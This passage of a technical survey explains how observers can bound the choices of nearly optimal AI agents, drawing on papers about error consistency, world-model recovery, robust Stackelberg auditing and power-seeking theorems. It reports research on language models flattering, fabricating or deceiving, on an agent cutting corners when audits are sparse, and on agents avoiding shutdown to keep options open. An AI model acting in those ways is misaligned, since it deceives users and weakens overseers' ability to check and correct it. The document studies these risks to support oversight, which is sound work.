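More capable agents are likely to have less slack on a given task. Faster hardware and better algorithms allow more search in the same time, as the progress on Tag shows. Training on rewards also tends to remove large mistakes first, since these are easiest to detect. If each trial ends in success or failure, an agent may need about 200 trials of each of two actions to detect a difference of 0.1 in their success rates, but about 20,000 to detect a difference of 0.01. We should therefore expect training to eliminate large mistakes but leave some small ones.

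But more capable agents also get harder tasks. People who once asked a system to choose between two treatments may later ask it to manage a patient's care for a year, which involves more options, steps and hidden information. The system's loss may be larger on the new task than it ever was on the old one. Even if its slack stays the same, the observer may have more possible actions to consider when predicting what it will do.

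Success rates don't show which effect is stronger. METR's time horizons, whether for a 50% or 80% success rate, don't distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that takes an action it estimates to be worse than another, so a 20% failure rate doesn't mean the slack is 0.2.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models make the same mistakes each time, a question closer to predictability. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided the error into *bias*, the error of the model's average answer, and *variance*, a measure of how much its answers differ from that average. They call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*.

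For example, suppose d1 is best for every patient and two agents each give d0 to 10% of them. One always gives d0 to the same type of patient, and the other picks the 10% at random. On a squared-error version of the measure, both agents have an average error of 0.2. All of this error is bias for the first agent, while 90% of it is variance for the second. If d1 is better than d0 by the same amount for every patient, the two agents also have the same average regret. Once an observer learns which type of patient the first agent gives d0, they can predict its choices exactly. For the second agent, they can only predict a 10% chance of d0 each time.

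Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on scientific and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. When models reasoned for longer, their errors were less consistent. This was partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. But among attempts at the same question, those with more reasoning than usual also had less consistent errors, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

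As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple optimisation program step by step. Bias fell much faster than variance as the models grew, which suggests that the larger models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

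A larger model can behave less randomly overall even when variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose a larger model reduces bias from 0.10 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.04. Variance rises from 50% to 67% of the error, although it has fallen by more than half. An observer who wants to predict individual actions needs to know the amount of variance as well as its share.

Extra computation can make a model more consistent. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, so 32 attempts left about one thirty-second of it. Averaging is practical for a multiple-choice question but often not for an agent acting in the world, which may be unable to undo its first attempt. Letting models reason longer also made their errors slightly more consistent, except in Sonnet 4.

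Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will probably fail on complex tasks in inconsistent ways, not by pursuing a stable goal. The evidence for this is limited. The main experiments used tasks with known correct answers, on which the researchers believe training had not rewarded the models for the wrong thing. They warn that if training does reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. The models date from 2025, and the researchers didn't measure how much expected utility, by the model's own estimates, each error lost. The results are therefore evidence about how regular the errors are, but not about whether λ rises or falls with scale.

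## Allowing for errors in the causal model and the goal

Corollary 2 allows the agent to choose imperfectly, but still assumes that the agent is right about the environment where the observer watched it and that the observer knows its goal. Errors in the agent's world model, or in the observer's idea of the agent's goal, reduce the same margin that slack does. In most of the examples below, every patient again takes the second drug, which fixes Z at 1. The guaranteed lead of d1 over d0 is then 0.53 at q = 0.9 and 0.02 at q = 0.6.

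### An agent that is nearly right about its environment

A grounded agent's world model matches the recorded frequencies exactly. Bellot and colleagues relax this by defining an *approximately grounded* agent, whose frequencies for each action differ from the recorded ones by at most τ. The observer has to choose a measure of this difference, such as the *total variation distance*, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 81 of every 100 patients on d1 have normal blood pressure and recover, and 9 have normal blood pressure and don't recover. An agent that believes these numbers are 71 and 19, and is right about everyone else, has an error of 0.1.

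The observer no longer knows exactly which frequencies the agent believes. Corollary 1 therefore takes the bound from Theorem 1, calculates it for every set of frequencies within τ of the record, and uses the lowest result. If the agent sees no context, the bound is the share of patients who already had Z = 1 and recovered on d1, plus the share who already had Z = 1 and failed on d0, minus 1. The agent may underestimate each share by up to τ, so the observer can exclude d0 when

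1.7q − 1 − 2τ > λ

At q = 0.9, an error of 0.1 per action lowers the bound from 0.53 to 0.33. At q = 0.6, an error of 0.01 is enough that we can no longer predict the action of even an exact maximiser. An error in the world model can have twice the effect of slack of the same size, because the agent may be too pessimistic about d1 and too optimistic about d0 at the same time.

Limited experience alone can produce errors of this size. If an agent has treated 100 patients with each drug at q = 0.9 and believes the frequencies it saw, its error will be about 0.05 per action on average. With 1,000 patients on each drug, the average error will be about 0.015.

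Bellot and colleagues illustrate approximate grounding with their medical case, where the bounds were −0.4 for d1's lead and −0.8 for d0's. They drew random distributions close to the recorded one, kept those within a total variation distance of 0.1, and took the lowest bound they found for each lead, which was −0.55 for d1's and −0.88 for d0's.

The true minimums are lower. The paper doesn't give them, but they can be calculated by hand. The first bound is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1, and lowering each share by 0.1 gives −0.6. The second is 0.2 + 0 − 1. Only the 0.2 can fall, because the other share is already zero, so the minimum is −0.9. Random sampling understates the fall because the worst case requires the whole error to affect the outcomes that matter, for both treatments at once, and few random draws come close to that. An observer who needs a guarantee should calculate the minimum directly.

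An error that is small overall can also be large for a small group. Suppose 2% of patients are over 90, and the agent sees each patient's age. An overall error of 0.01 could fall entirely within this group, making the error there 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. If 90% of these patients have normal blood pressure and the usual success rates apply, the bound for them falls from 0.53 to −0.47. With τ = 0.01, the observer can be sure of excluding d0 only for groups that make up more than about 4% of patients.

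### A goal that only partly matches the record

The observer may record one measure of success while the agent pursues another. In one of the paper's examples, the medical AI pursues its own notion of disease progression, Y\*, instead of the recorded biomarker Y. Behaviour alone doesn't reveal an agent's goal, so Bellot and colleagues assume a limited connection between the two. When the biomarker shows success, the agent also counts the case as a success with probability at least α. The lower bound on d1's lead is then

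α · P_d1(Z = 1, Y = 1) − 1

With α = 0.9, this is 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64, and the corresponding bound for d0 is 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. The observer doesn't need to know how Y and Y\* are related after the shift, because the bound is based on the worst case for every patient whose blood pressure the drug changes.

This assumption is much weaker than it looks. Even with α = 1, the bound for d1 is −0.6, compared with −0.4 for an agent with the recorded goal. The difference of 0.2 is the share of patients with normal blood pressure who failed on d0. These failures counted against d0 under the recorded goal, but the assumption covers only successes, so the agent might regard every one of these failures as a success. For example, an agent might aim for patients not to come back to the clinic, which is true of most patients who recover and also of those who die.

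In the running example at q = 0.9, the same assumption with α = 0.9 gives a bound of 0.9 × 0.81 − 1 ≈ −0.27, so the observer can no longer exclude d0. No environment or value of α would let the observer exclude it, because α times a probability can't exceed 1 and so the bound can't rise above zero.

The prediction returns if the match also holds for failures, so that the agent counts at least 90% of recorded failures as failures. The bound is then

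0.9 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.72 − 1 = 0.38

To judge whether an agent's goal resembles the intended one, an observer should therefore look at how the agent treats failures as well as successes. For an exact maximiser, a match of about 66% in both directions is enough to rule out d0 at q = 0.9, but at q = 0.6 the match must exceed 98%.

The table shows d1's guaranteed lead after the observer allows for different errors. A positive number means that they can exclude d0.

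| Error allowed for | q = 0.9 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Slack of 0.1 | 0.43 | −0.08 |
| World-model error of 0.1 per action | 0.33 | −0.18 |
| Goal matches 90% of successes and 90% of failures | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| All three of these errors together | 0.10 | −0.36 |
| Goal matches 90% of successes, with failures unknown | −0.27 | −0.51 |

The sizes of these errors aren't directly comparable, since there is no reason to assume that a slack of 0.1 is as likely as a 10% mismatch in goals. But slack and world-model errors each reduce the lead by a limited amount, so the prediction still holds if the lead is large enough. An unknown goal is the most serious problem, because no lead is large enough without some assumption about how the agent values failures.

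Some goals don't fit this calculation. Bellot and colleagues mention that developers might train an agent never to take actions that count as harmful, whatever their expected utility. If such a rule forbids d1, the agent will choose d0 however much higher d1's expected utility is.

### What causal knowledge can restore

Most of the lead at q = 0.6 disappeared because the observer knew nothing about how the other 40% of patients would respond once the drug normalised their blood pressure. Knowing what causes recovery can restore much of that lead. Bellot and colleagues consider a recorded variable W that accounts for every link between blood pressure and recovery except the effect of blood pressure itself. Patients with the same W then respond to treatment in the same way whether their blood pressure is normal naturally or because of a drug.

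Suppose W is fitness. Half of the patients with naturally normal blood pressure are fit, and their success rates are as follows:

| | d1 | d0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit, normal blood pressure | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Unfit, normal blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.15 |

These average to the usual 0.9 and 0.2. At q = 0.6, fit patients with normal pressure make up 30% of all patients, and so do unfit ones. The remaining 40% could all be fit, all unfit or anything in between, so after everyone takes the drug, the fit share is between 30% and 70%. The success rate of d1 is lowest when the fit share is 30%:

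0.95 × 0.3 + 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.88

The success rate of d0 is highest when the fit share is 70%:

0.25 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.22

The guaranteed lead is therefore 0.66, compared with 0.02 without this knowledge. It would be 0.70 if the observer also knew that neither treatment changes a patient's fitness, because d1 leads by 0.70 in both groups.

This knowledge helps predict the agent only if the agent's world model has the same structure. A grounded agent has the right frequencies for the original environment, but it may believe that some hidden factor makes drug-treated patients respond differently. Bellot and colleagues suggest telling the agent about the structure so that it can update its model, but the observer then has to trust that it did.

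Structural assumptions also make errors in the world model more harmful, because the observer now uses what the agent believes about 30% of patients to predict what it believes about up to 70%. If the agent has an error of 0.1 per action and all of it concerns the success rates of the relevant group, the lead can fall by 0.47, from 0.66 to 0.19. Without a structural assumption, the lead can fall by only 0.20, but that leaves it at −0.18, which is much worse.

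### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

An observer who learned the agent's world model could avoid many of these allowances. The observer could ask the agent, but Bellot and colleagues warn that a language model's answer may not match what it later does. Other researchers have worked out how to recover a world model from an agent's choices, even when those choices are only approximately optimal.

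Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved the theorem that Levine describes, about agents with low regret under many interventions. An observer can infer an unknown probability from the point at which such an agent switches treatments. Suppose nobody takes the second drug and the observer knows the success rates but not q. The observer gives a fraction m of patients, chosen at random, a different drug that forces Z to 0, and tells the agent the value of m. The share of patients with normal blood pressure falls to (1 − m)q, and an optimal agent switches from d1 to d0 when this share reaches 0.3. If the agent switches at m = 0.25, q is 0.3/0.75 = 0.4.

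If the agent's regret in the true environment can be as high as 0.05, a switch at m = 0.25 implies only that q is between 0.33 and 0.47. Halving the regret halves the width of this range. Richens and Everitt's Theorem 2 extends this to whole causal models, though the observer may then miss weak causal links.

Their Theorem 3 gives the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret after an intervention. In the running example, an agent that is wrong about q by 0.05 but otherwise chooses optimally can lose at most 0.05, because it picks the wrong treatment only when the two treatments differ in value by no more than that.

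The theorems have demanding conditions. The observer must know the utility function, and the agent must do well under every local change to the environment and every random mixture of such changes. An observer who has seen all this behaviour already knows how the agent responds to those changes, so the recovered model is most useful for predicting how the agent would act with a new goal. The agent's action can't affect anything else in the environment that matters to its utility. This rules out a treatment that works by lowering blood pressure, and most plans with several steps.

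In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents whose actions do change the environment. They assume that the agent can see which situation it is in and can eventually get from any situation to any other. The observer gives the agent goals made up of sub-goals in a fixed order. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*, n. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best attainable chance, where δ is the agent's *failure rate*.

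This δ is a percentage of the best attainable chance, so it isn't the same as slack. A failure rate of 10% allows a shortfall of 0.09 if the best attainable chance is 0.9, but only 0.002 if it is 0.02.

The observer can estimate how likely an action is to succeed by offering the agent a choice between two goals that depend on the number of successes. Suppose a robot arm tries to pick up a part ten times and succeeds with probability 0.7 each time. For each value of r, the observer lets the arm choose between succeeding at most r times and succeeding more than r times, and the arm's first movement commits it to one of these goals. The arm has a 65% chance of more than six successes but only a 38% chance of more than seven, so an optimal agent chooses "more than r" up to r = 6 and "at most r" from r = 7. The observer can infer from this switch that the probability of success is between about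 0.645 and 0.74. For an agent with a failure rate of 10%, this range widens only to between about 0.635 and 0.75.

In general, if the true probability of some result is P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The table gives this limit for P = 0.9.

| Goal depth n | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 50% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
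| 101 | 0.045 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 1,001 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.042 |

An agent that is poor at very long tasks can thus reveal as much about its environment as one that is good at shorter ones. An agent that plans only for the immediate result of its next action reveals nothing about these probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It would choose the same treatment whether the success rates were 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.02 and 0.01.

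The limit is less useful for rare events. For P = 0.001, n = 101 and δ = 10%, it is 0.0047, nearly five times P. The agent could therefore meet this standard of competence without knowing about a side effect that occurs once in a thousand cases.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. But the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the depth of goals the agent could achieve with low average regret. This suggests that good average performance can be enough to recover an accurate model in simple environments, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

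The method recovers the true probabilities if the agent is competent in the true environment. But to predict the agent's choices, an observer needs the probabilities in the agent's world model, which may be wrong. Richens and colleagues point out that the same procedure recovers these if, according to that model, the agent's chance of success is within the failure rate of the best attainable chance. In either case, the agent must pursue the goals it is given. If it pursues a goal of its own instead, the observer will misinterpret what its choices imply about the probabilities and recover the wrong model.

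A model recovered this way may not cover the interventions that an observer cares about. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can achieve every goal optimally without knowing which of two variables causes the other, if both change in the same step. If giving the second drug is one of the agent's own actions, the observer can ask it to bet on the results. If they find that the agent expects success rates of 0.9 and 0.2 for patients on the drug, each to within 0.045, they can be sure of a lead of at least 0.70 − 0.09 = 0.61, whatever q is. But if only someone else can give the drug, the recovered model may not show how the agent expects patients to respond to it.

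### Agents that randomise, see little or are competent only at some tasks

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose at random. The failure rate then has to be below 50%, because an agent that tosses a coin for every bet has at least half the best attainable chance of winning, yet its choices reveal nothing. Randomness also makes the recovered model less precise. For P = 0.9, a failure rate of 10% and goals of depth 201, the error is at most about 0.054, compared with 0.032 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

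Cifuentes also proved that the result holds when the agent can't fully observe its situation, even if all situations look the same to it. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the goals in the proof depend on the true situation and have no deadline. After a first move that places the bet, the agent can achieve them optimally by acting at random, so only the first move requires any knowledge of the environment. Cifuentes notes that the agent might achieve such a goal without realising it, and that the result might fail if delays were penalised. If the goals referred only to what the agent can see, it could be optimal without knowing how the underlying environment works.

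Another problem is that few agents are equally competent at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the current situation. They prove that unless such an agent is exactly optimal, its failure rate gets arbitrarily close to 100% on some sufficiently deep goals. Intuitively, small losses multiply. An agent that is 99% as likely as the best agent to complete each of 500 independent steps is less than 1% as likely to complete all of them.

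Lu and colleagues therefore test the agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, such as what happens when it takes a certain action in a certain situation. If its failure rate on goals about that transition is at most δ, which must be below 50%, the error in the recovered probability is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

For P = 0.9, δ = 10% and n = 101, this is about 0.017, compared with 0.045 from the earlier formula. But the second term doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper, so the earlier formula gives the smaller limit once n exceeds about 1,500.

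Their algorithm needs the true probability of a transition as an input, and it certifies the transition only if that probability lies within the range implied by the agent's choices. It can therefore check whether an agent is right about something the evaluator already knows, but it can't discover the agent's beliefs about an environment that nobody understands. An observer could assume approximate grounding only for the certified transitions and allow for the worst case elsewhere.

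### Exact maximisation with the wrong world model

So far, the errors in the world model have been small. They can be larger if the agent can't represent the truth at all. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this possibility to explain why language models flatter users, make things up or deceive. In its theory, the agent maximises expected utility exactly, but every world model available to it is wrong. The paper calls such a set of models *misspecified*.

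The agent adopts whichever of its models best fits the results of its own actions, then takes the best action under that model. That action determines the results it sees next. An action is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if it is the best action under a model that best fits the results of taking it.

Suppose the treatment agent can't see blood pressure and assumes that every patient responds to exactly one of the two treatments. If d1 succeeds with probability θ, it concludes that d0 must succeed with probability 1 − θ. What happens next depends on the true success rates:

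| True success rates of d1 and d0 | Best action after trying only d1 | Best action after trying only d0 | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 and 0.44 | d1 | d1 | Always d1 |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | d0 | d1 | Keeps switching, with d0 for a third of patients |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | d1 | d0 | Stays with whichever it tried first |

In the second row, each treatment fails more often than it succeeds, so the agent keeps concluding that the other must be better. An observer who saw it give d0 to a third of patients might think that it chose partly at random or had a slack of 0.1. If they assumed that slack in a hospital where d1 has a success rate of 0.9 and d0 has 0.6, they would rule out d0, because d1's lead of 0.3 is well above the slack. But an agent that started with d0 there would see it succeed 60% of the time, infer that d1 succeeds only 40% of the time, and keep giving d0.

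Xu and colleagues predict long-run behaviour by elimination. The observer starts with all the actions and keeps only those that are best under at least one model the agent could learn from taking the actions still on the list, repeating this until the list stops shrinking. With success rates of 0.54 and 0.44, this removes d0 even though the agent's world model is wrong. In the other two cases, both treatments remain. The method applies to agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and whose choices become optimal given those beliefs. The observer also has to know which world models the agent can represent.

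A small τ does not allow for this kind of error. Approximate grounding limits the agent's error about every action, including those it rarely takes, but here the agent's beliefs about an untried treatment can be badly wrong. Forced exploration can sometimes help. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the agent would switch to d1 permanently if it had to give d1 to more than a fifth of its patients. But if d1 were worse than d0 in all its world models, no evidence could change its choice.

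Xu and colleagues also ran experiments on six families of language models. They report that, as their theory predicts, the models behaved safely only within limited ranges of reward settings, and they conclude that the standard assumption of a correct world model can't explain the models' behaviour. These results alone don't show that a wrong world model was responsible, because slack or a different goal could also cause a language model to depart from the standard prediction.

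Raising the stakes could help to distinguish slack from a wrong world model. If a recovery becomes ten times as valuable to the agent, d1's lead in the second row of the table rises from 0.1 to 1, so an agent with correct success rates and a fixed slack of 0.1 can no longer prescribe d0. An agent with the wrong world model would keep switching as before, because multiplying every utility by ten doesn't change which treatment it believes is better.

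## Deciding what to rely on when several actions remain possible

Suppose a hospital gives every patient the second drug and wants to be sure that the agent will not prescribe d0. The observer has to combine the separate calculations into one answer. If d0 remains possible, the hospital has to decide what to do.

### From a bound to a decision

The observer can proceed as follows:

1. Name the unwanted action, an alternative to compare it with, and the situation in which the agent will choose.
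2. Compute the lowest gap between the two actions that fits the record. For d1's lead over d0, this is 1.7q − 1.
3. Subtract 2τ for errors in the agent's world model and 2η for errors in the observer's own calculations.
4. Compare the remainder with λ, and exclude the action only if the remainder is larger.
5. Report the remainder as well as the verdict.

The table works through two hospitals with τ = 0.1, η = 0.02 and λ = 0.05.

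| | q = 0.9 | q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest lead of d1 over d0 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| After subtracting 0.20 for the agent's world model | 0.33 | −0.01 |
| After subtracting 0.04 for the observer's errors | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| Is d0 excluded at a slack of 0.05? | Yes | No |
| Slack for which d0 is excluded | Any below 0.29 | None |

At q = 0.9, the agent might prescribe d0 only if it accepted a loss of at least 29 successes per hundred patients. This threshold is more useful to the hospital than a simple "yes", because λ is usually the hardest of these numbers to measure. Someone who thinks 0.05 is too optimistic can substitute 0.15, and the conclusion still holds.

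At q = 0.7, the observer couldn't exclude d0 even for an exact maximiser, so making the agent choose more carefully wouldn't help. Better evidence about its world model would help, since a τ below 0.05 would leave a remainder above 0.05. The negative remainder means only that d0 might be the better treatment under some world model that the observer can't rule out, not that the agent is likely to prescribe it.

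The verdict at q = 0.9 requires a limit on the loss from each choice. If the observer knows only that the agent's expected regret is at most 0.05, they can conclude that it prescribes d0 at most 0.05/0.29, or about 17%, of the time. The procedure also assumes that the agent has the recorded goal.

The observer should name an action rather than a motive, because behaviour reveals much less about motives. Bellot and colleagues show this for one definition of fairness. Under this definition, a decision is fair to a patient if the agent's world model implies that the patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Suppose 60% of one group recover on d1. The agent might believe that all of them would have recovered as members of the other group, or that none would. The difference it expects in their recovery rate can be anything from −0.6 to 0.4, and observing its behaviour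 can't narrow this range. The observer therefore can't establish that the agent means to be unfair, or that it is close to fair.

### Gathering evidence and changing incentives

When d0 remains possible, the observer can watch the agent in another environment, which must already resemble the one where they want to predict its actions. Recording more patients at q = 0.7 would reduce sampling error but leave the bound at 0.19.

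For example, the hospital could first give the second drug to a trial group. To be safe, it could have the agent give everyone in the trial d1, and 90% of them would recover. The observer can then take the evidence for d1 from the trial and the evidence against d0 from the ordinary record, where 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of patients had normal blood pressure and failed on d0. The bound rises to

0.90 + 0.56 − 1 = 0.46

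Subtracting the same 0.24 leaves 0.22, so the observer can exclude d0 even though no one in the trial received it. With 100 patients in the trial, the recovery rate has a standard error of 0.03, small compared with this margin. As with the fasting ward, this inference holds only if the agent also learns from the trial.

The designers can also change the agent's incentives. At q = 0.7 the remainder is −0.05 and the slack is 0.05, so d1 needs a bonus of more than 0.10. A bonus of 0.15 raises the remainder to 0.10, which exceeds the slack. The designers should restrict the bonus to patients on the second drug. For other patients, an exact maximiser that sees only q should switch from d0 to d1 at q = 0.3, but the bonus would make it switch at 0.15, so it would prescribe the worse treatment when q is between 0.15 and 0.3.

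Raising the stakes is less reliable than adding a bonus. At q = 0.75 the remainder is 0.035, and making a recovery twice as valuable to the agent doubles it to 0.07, which exceeds a fixed slack of 0.05. At q = 0.7 the remainder is negative, and the same change doubles it from −0.05 to −0.10. Raising the stakes also doesn't help if the agent's slack grows in proportion to them. Either incentive works only if it changes what the agent itself values, and changing the agent's instructions or training reward may not do that.

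### Planning for a nearly optimal response

The hospital could also accept that d0 remains possible and choose a plan that works either way, such as stocking both treatments. Planning is harder when the agent sees the plan and responds to it, because the plan then affects which actions remain possible. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player, the *leader*, commits to a plan and another, the *follower*, observes it and then acts.

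*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) studies these games for airport security, where guards commit to a randomised patrol and an attacker may watch before choosing a target. The paper introduces the idea with a small table of payoffs, which also fits a company that audits an AI agent's work. Each cell lists the company's payoff first.

| | Agent cuts corners | Agent works carefully |
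|---|---|---|
| Company doesn't audit | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Company audits | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

An audit lowers the company's payoff by 1, and careful work raises it by 2 compared with careless work. The agent gains 1 by cutting corners unnoticed and 2 by doing careful work that the company audits.

Suppose the company announces that it will audit a fraction v of the work, chosen at random. Careful work is then worth 2v to the agent and cutting corners is worth 1 − v, so careful work is worth 3v − 1 more. An exact maximiser works carefully if v is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3 it is indifferent, and the standard solution assumes that it works carefully because the company prefers that. The company therefore audits a third of the work and expects a payoff of 4 − 1/3 ≈ 3.67.

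This plan is risky if the agent has a slack of 0.5, because the agent may cut corners and reduce the company's payoff to 1.67. If the company audits half of the work instead, the agent's payoff is 0.5 higher for careful work than for cutting corners, and the company gets 3.5. The company gives up 0.17 to avoid a possible loss of 2.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, define the general problem. For each plan x, let R(x) be the set of responses that fall short of the follower's best response by less than λ. The leader chooses x to maximise

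min over responses j in R(x) of the leader's payoff from x and j

The leader assumes the follower will choose the response in R(x) that is worst for the leader, although the follower may not be trying to harm it. The definition leaves out responses that are exactly λ worse than the best. If it included them, the company would have to audit slightly more than half of the work. There would then be no best plan, because the company could always do a little better by auditing closer to half.

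| Agent's slack | Share of work to audit | Company's guaranteed payoff | Guaranteed payoff if it still audits a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 3.50 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 | All | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| More than 2 | None | 2.00 | 1.67 |

Once the slack exceeds 2, auditing can't rule out careless work, so the company does best by never auditing and saving the cost. But this isn't the best plan for every agent that falls short of exact maximisation. At a slack of 0.5, never auditing guarantees only 2, while the plan that accounts for the actual slack guarantees 3.5. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which the standard plan and the plan that allows for any response each guarantee at least 0.25 less than the best robust plan, on a scale from 0 to 1.

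They also prove that a small slack usually reduces the leader's payoff only slightly. Suppose the leader has a plan that makes the response it wants better than all others by a margin G. If the slack λ is less than G, the leader can mix this plan into the standard one with weight λ/G, which makes the wanted response better than the others by at least λ. In the example, always auditing gives careful work a lead of 2, so a slack of 0.5 requires a weight of 0.25. The company then audits 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 = 1/2 of the work, as before. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the leader loses at most λ/G compared with the standard solution.

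As in Corollary 2, the reason for the slack doesn't matter, so λ can also cover the leader's errors about the follower's payoffs. If the company's figures for the agent's payoffs could each be wrong by up to 0.1, it can add 0.2 to λ and solve the same problem.

Finding the best robust plan can take a lot of computation. Gan and colleagues give a method that checks every set of responses that might remain possible, which means about 1,000 sets for 10 responses and about a trillion for 40. They prove that even getting close to the best plan is NP-hard in general, whereas the standard plan for an exact maximiser is easy to compute.

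Pita and colleagues tested robust plans on students in a game modelled on Los Angeles International Airport. Three pirates guarded eight doors, and each student tried to steal treasure from an unguarded one. Each point was worth 15 cents. The researchers assumed a slack of 2.5 points, or about 38 cents, which left three or four doors as possible choices. They picked this figure partly because the resulting plan differed from both the standard plan and the one that allowed for any response. They left finding a better way to choose it to future work.

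Allowing for slack helped most in games where a participant's nearly optimal choice could lose the guards many points. In those games, the version that did best also assumed that people start out thinking every door is equally likely to be guarded and revise this belief slowly. In one such game, where participants were told the true probabilities, this version averaged −0.33 points, compared with −2.19 for the standard plan. In another game, where nearly optimal choices did less damage, the standard plan did significantly better than the robust ones. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the leader doesn't need to change its plan to allow for slack, because any choice that is worse for the follower is better for the leader.

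A leader who knows more about how the follower chooses can plan for fewer responses. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm) considers games with several moves in which the follower looks only a limited number of moves ahead. The leader is unsure how the follower values the positions where its search stops. If there are several followers, they may settle on any one of several equilibria. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) proposes planning for the one that is worst for the leader.

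### Predictions that hold for most goals

These methods require the observer to know roughly what the agent wants, but some predictions about AI are supposed to hold for most goals. For example, an agent might avoid being switched off because it could achieve few goals afterwards. In 2021 Alexander Turner and co-authors proved a result of this kind for exact maximisers. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended it to many agents that don't maximise. Seeking power here means reaching situations from which an agent could do well under a wide range of goals, for instance by staying alive or keeping its options open.

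In their example, the video-game character Pac-Man dies if it goes left. If it goes right, it survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the agent values dying, the cherry and the apple at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Dying is best in two of the six possible orders, so an exact maximiser survives in the other four.

The general argument starts from any order in which the agent chooses to die. Swapping the value of dying with that of either the cherry or the apple gives an order in which the agent survives. These swaps never produce the same order twice, so at least twice as many orders lead to survival as to death.

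Turner and Tadepalli apply this argument to any decision procedure with an adjustable input, such as a utility function or the reward used in training. Suppose that whenever an input makes the outcomes in a set A more likely than those in a set B, n rearrangements of that input make B more likely, and that the rearranged inputs are all permitted and different from one another. The procedure is then *retargetable* from A to B, and among all the rearrangements of any input, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. If going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, n can be as high as 500.

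The argument doesn't require the agent to choose well. It covers Boltzmann choice, taking the best of a few randomly drawn options, choosing at random from some top fraction of the options, and even minimising utility. The table counts the six orders in the Pac-Man example under different rules, the last of which isn't one of Turner and Tadepalli's.

| Rule of choice | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
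|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimise utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann choice with β = 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Slack of 5, but always go left if the slack allows it | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The agent that accepts any outcome worth at least 3 satisfies the theorem, since none of the six orders makes it more likely to die than to survive. But in four of them death and survival are equally likely, so the prediction is much weaker than for an exact maximiser.

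The agent in the last row has a habit of going left. Dying is within its slack when it is worth 5 or 10, which is true in four orders. Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities, but this agent's choice also depends on an option's direction. Knowing only that an agent has a slack of 5 is therefore not enough to conclude that it survives under most goals.

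An agent also has to be capable enough to reach the larger set of outcomes. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player explores a temple, and most of the possible outcomes lie outside the first room. An early learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave that room, so no change in reward could retarget it to the outcomes beyond. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much more successfully. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that agents trained with them will therefore tend more strongly to keep their options open.

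### Does a result about most goals describe trained agents?

The theorem counts every rearrangement of an input once, but developers don't choose rewards at random. In the Pac-Man example, a developer who wants the character to die can assign the highest value to dying, and an exact maximiser will then die every time, even though most other rearrangements would have led it to survive. To turn the count into a probability for a real system, an observer needs to know how likely developers are to choose each reward.

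The count also depends on what the reward is attached to. Suppose the character in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five available actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the reward is attached to the immediate action, most rearrangements favour one of the other four actions, and the character dies. If it is attached to the final outcome, most rearrangements favour climbing down, because survival gives access to more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over immediate actions less worrying but less useful in practice.

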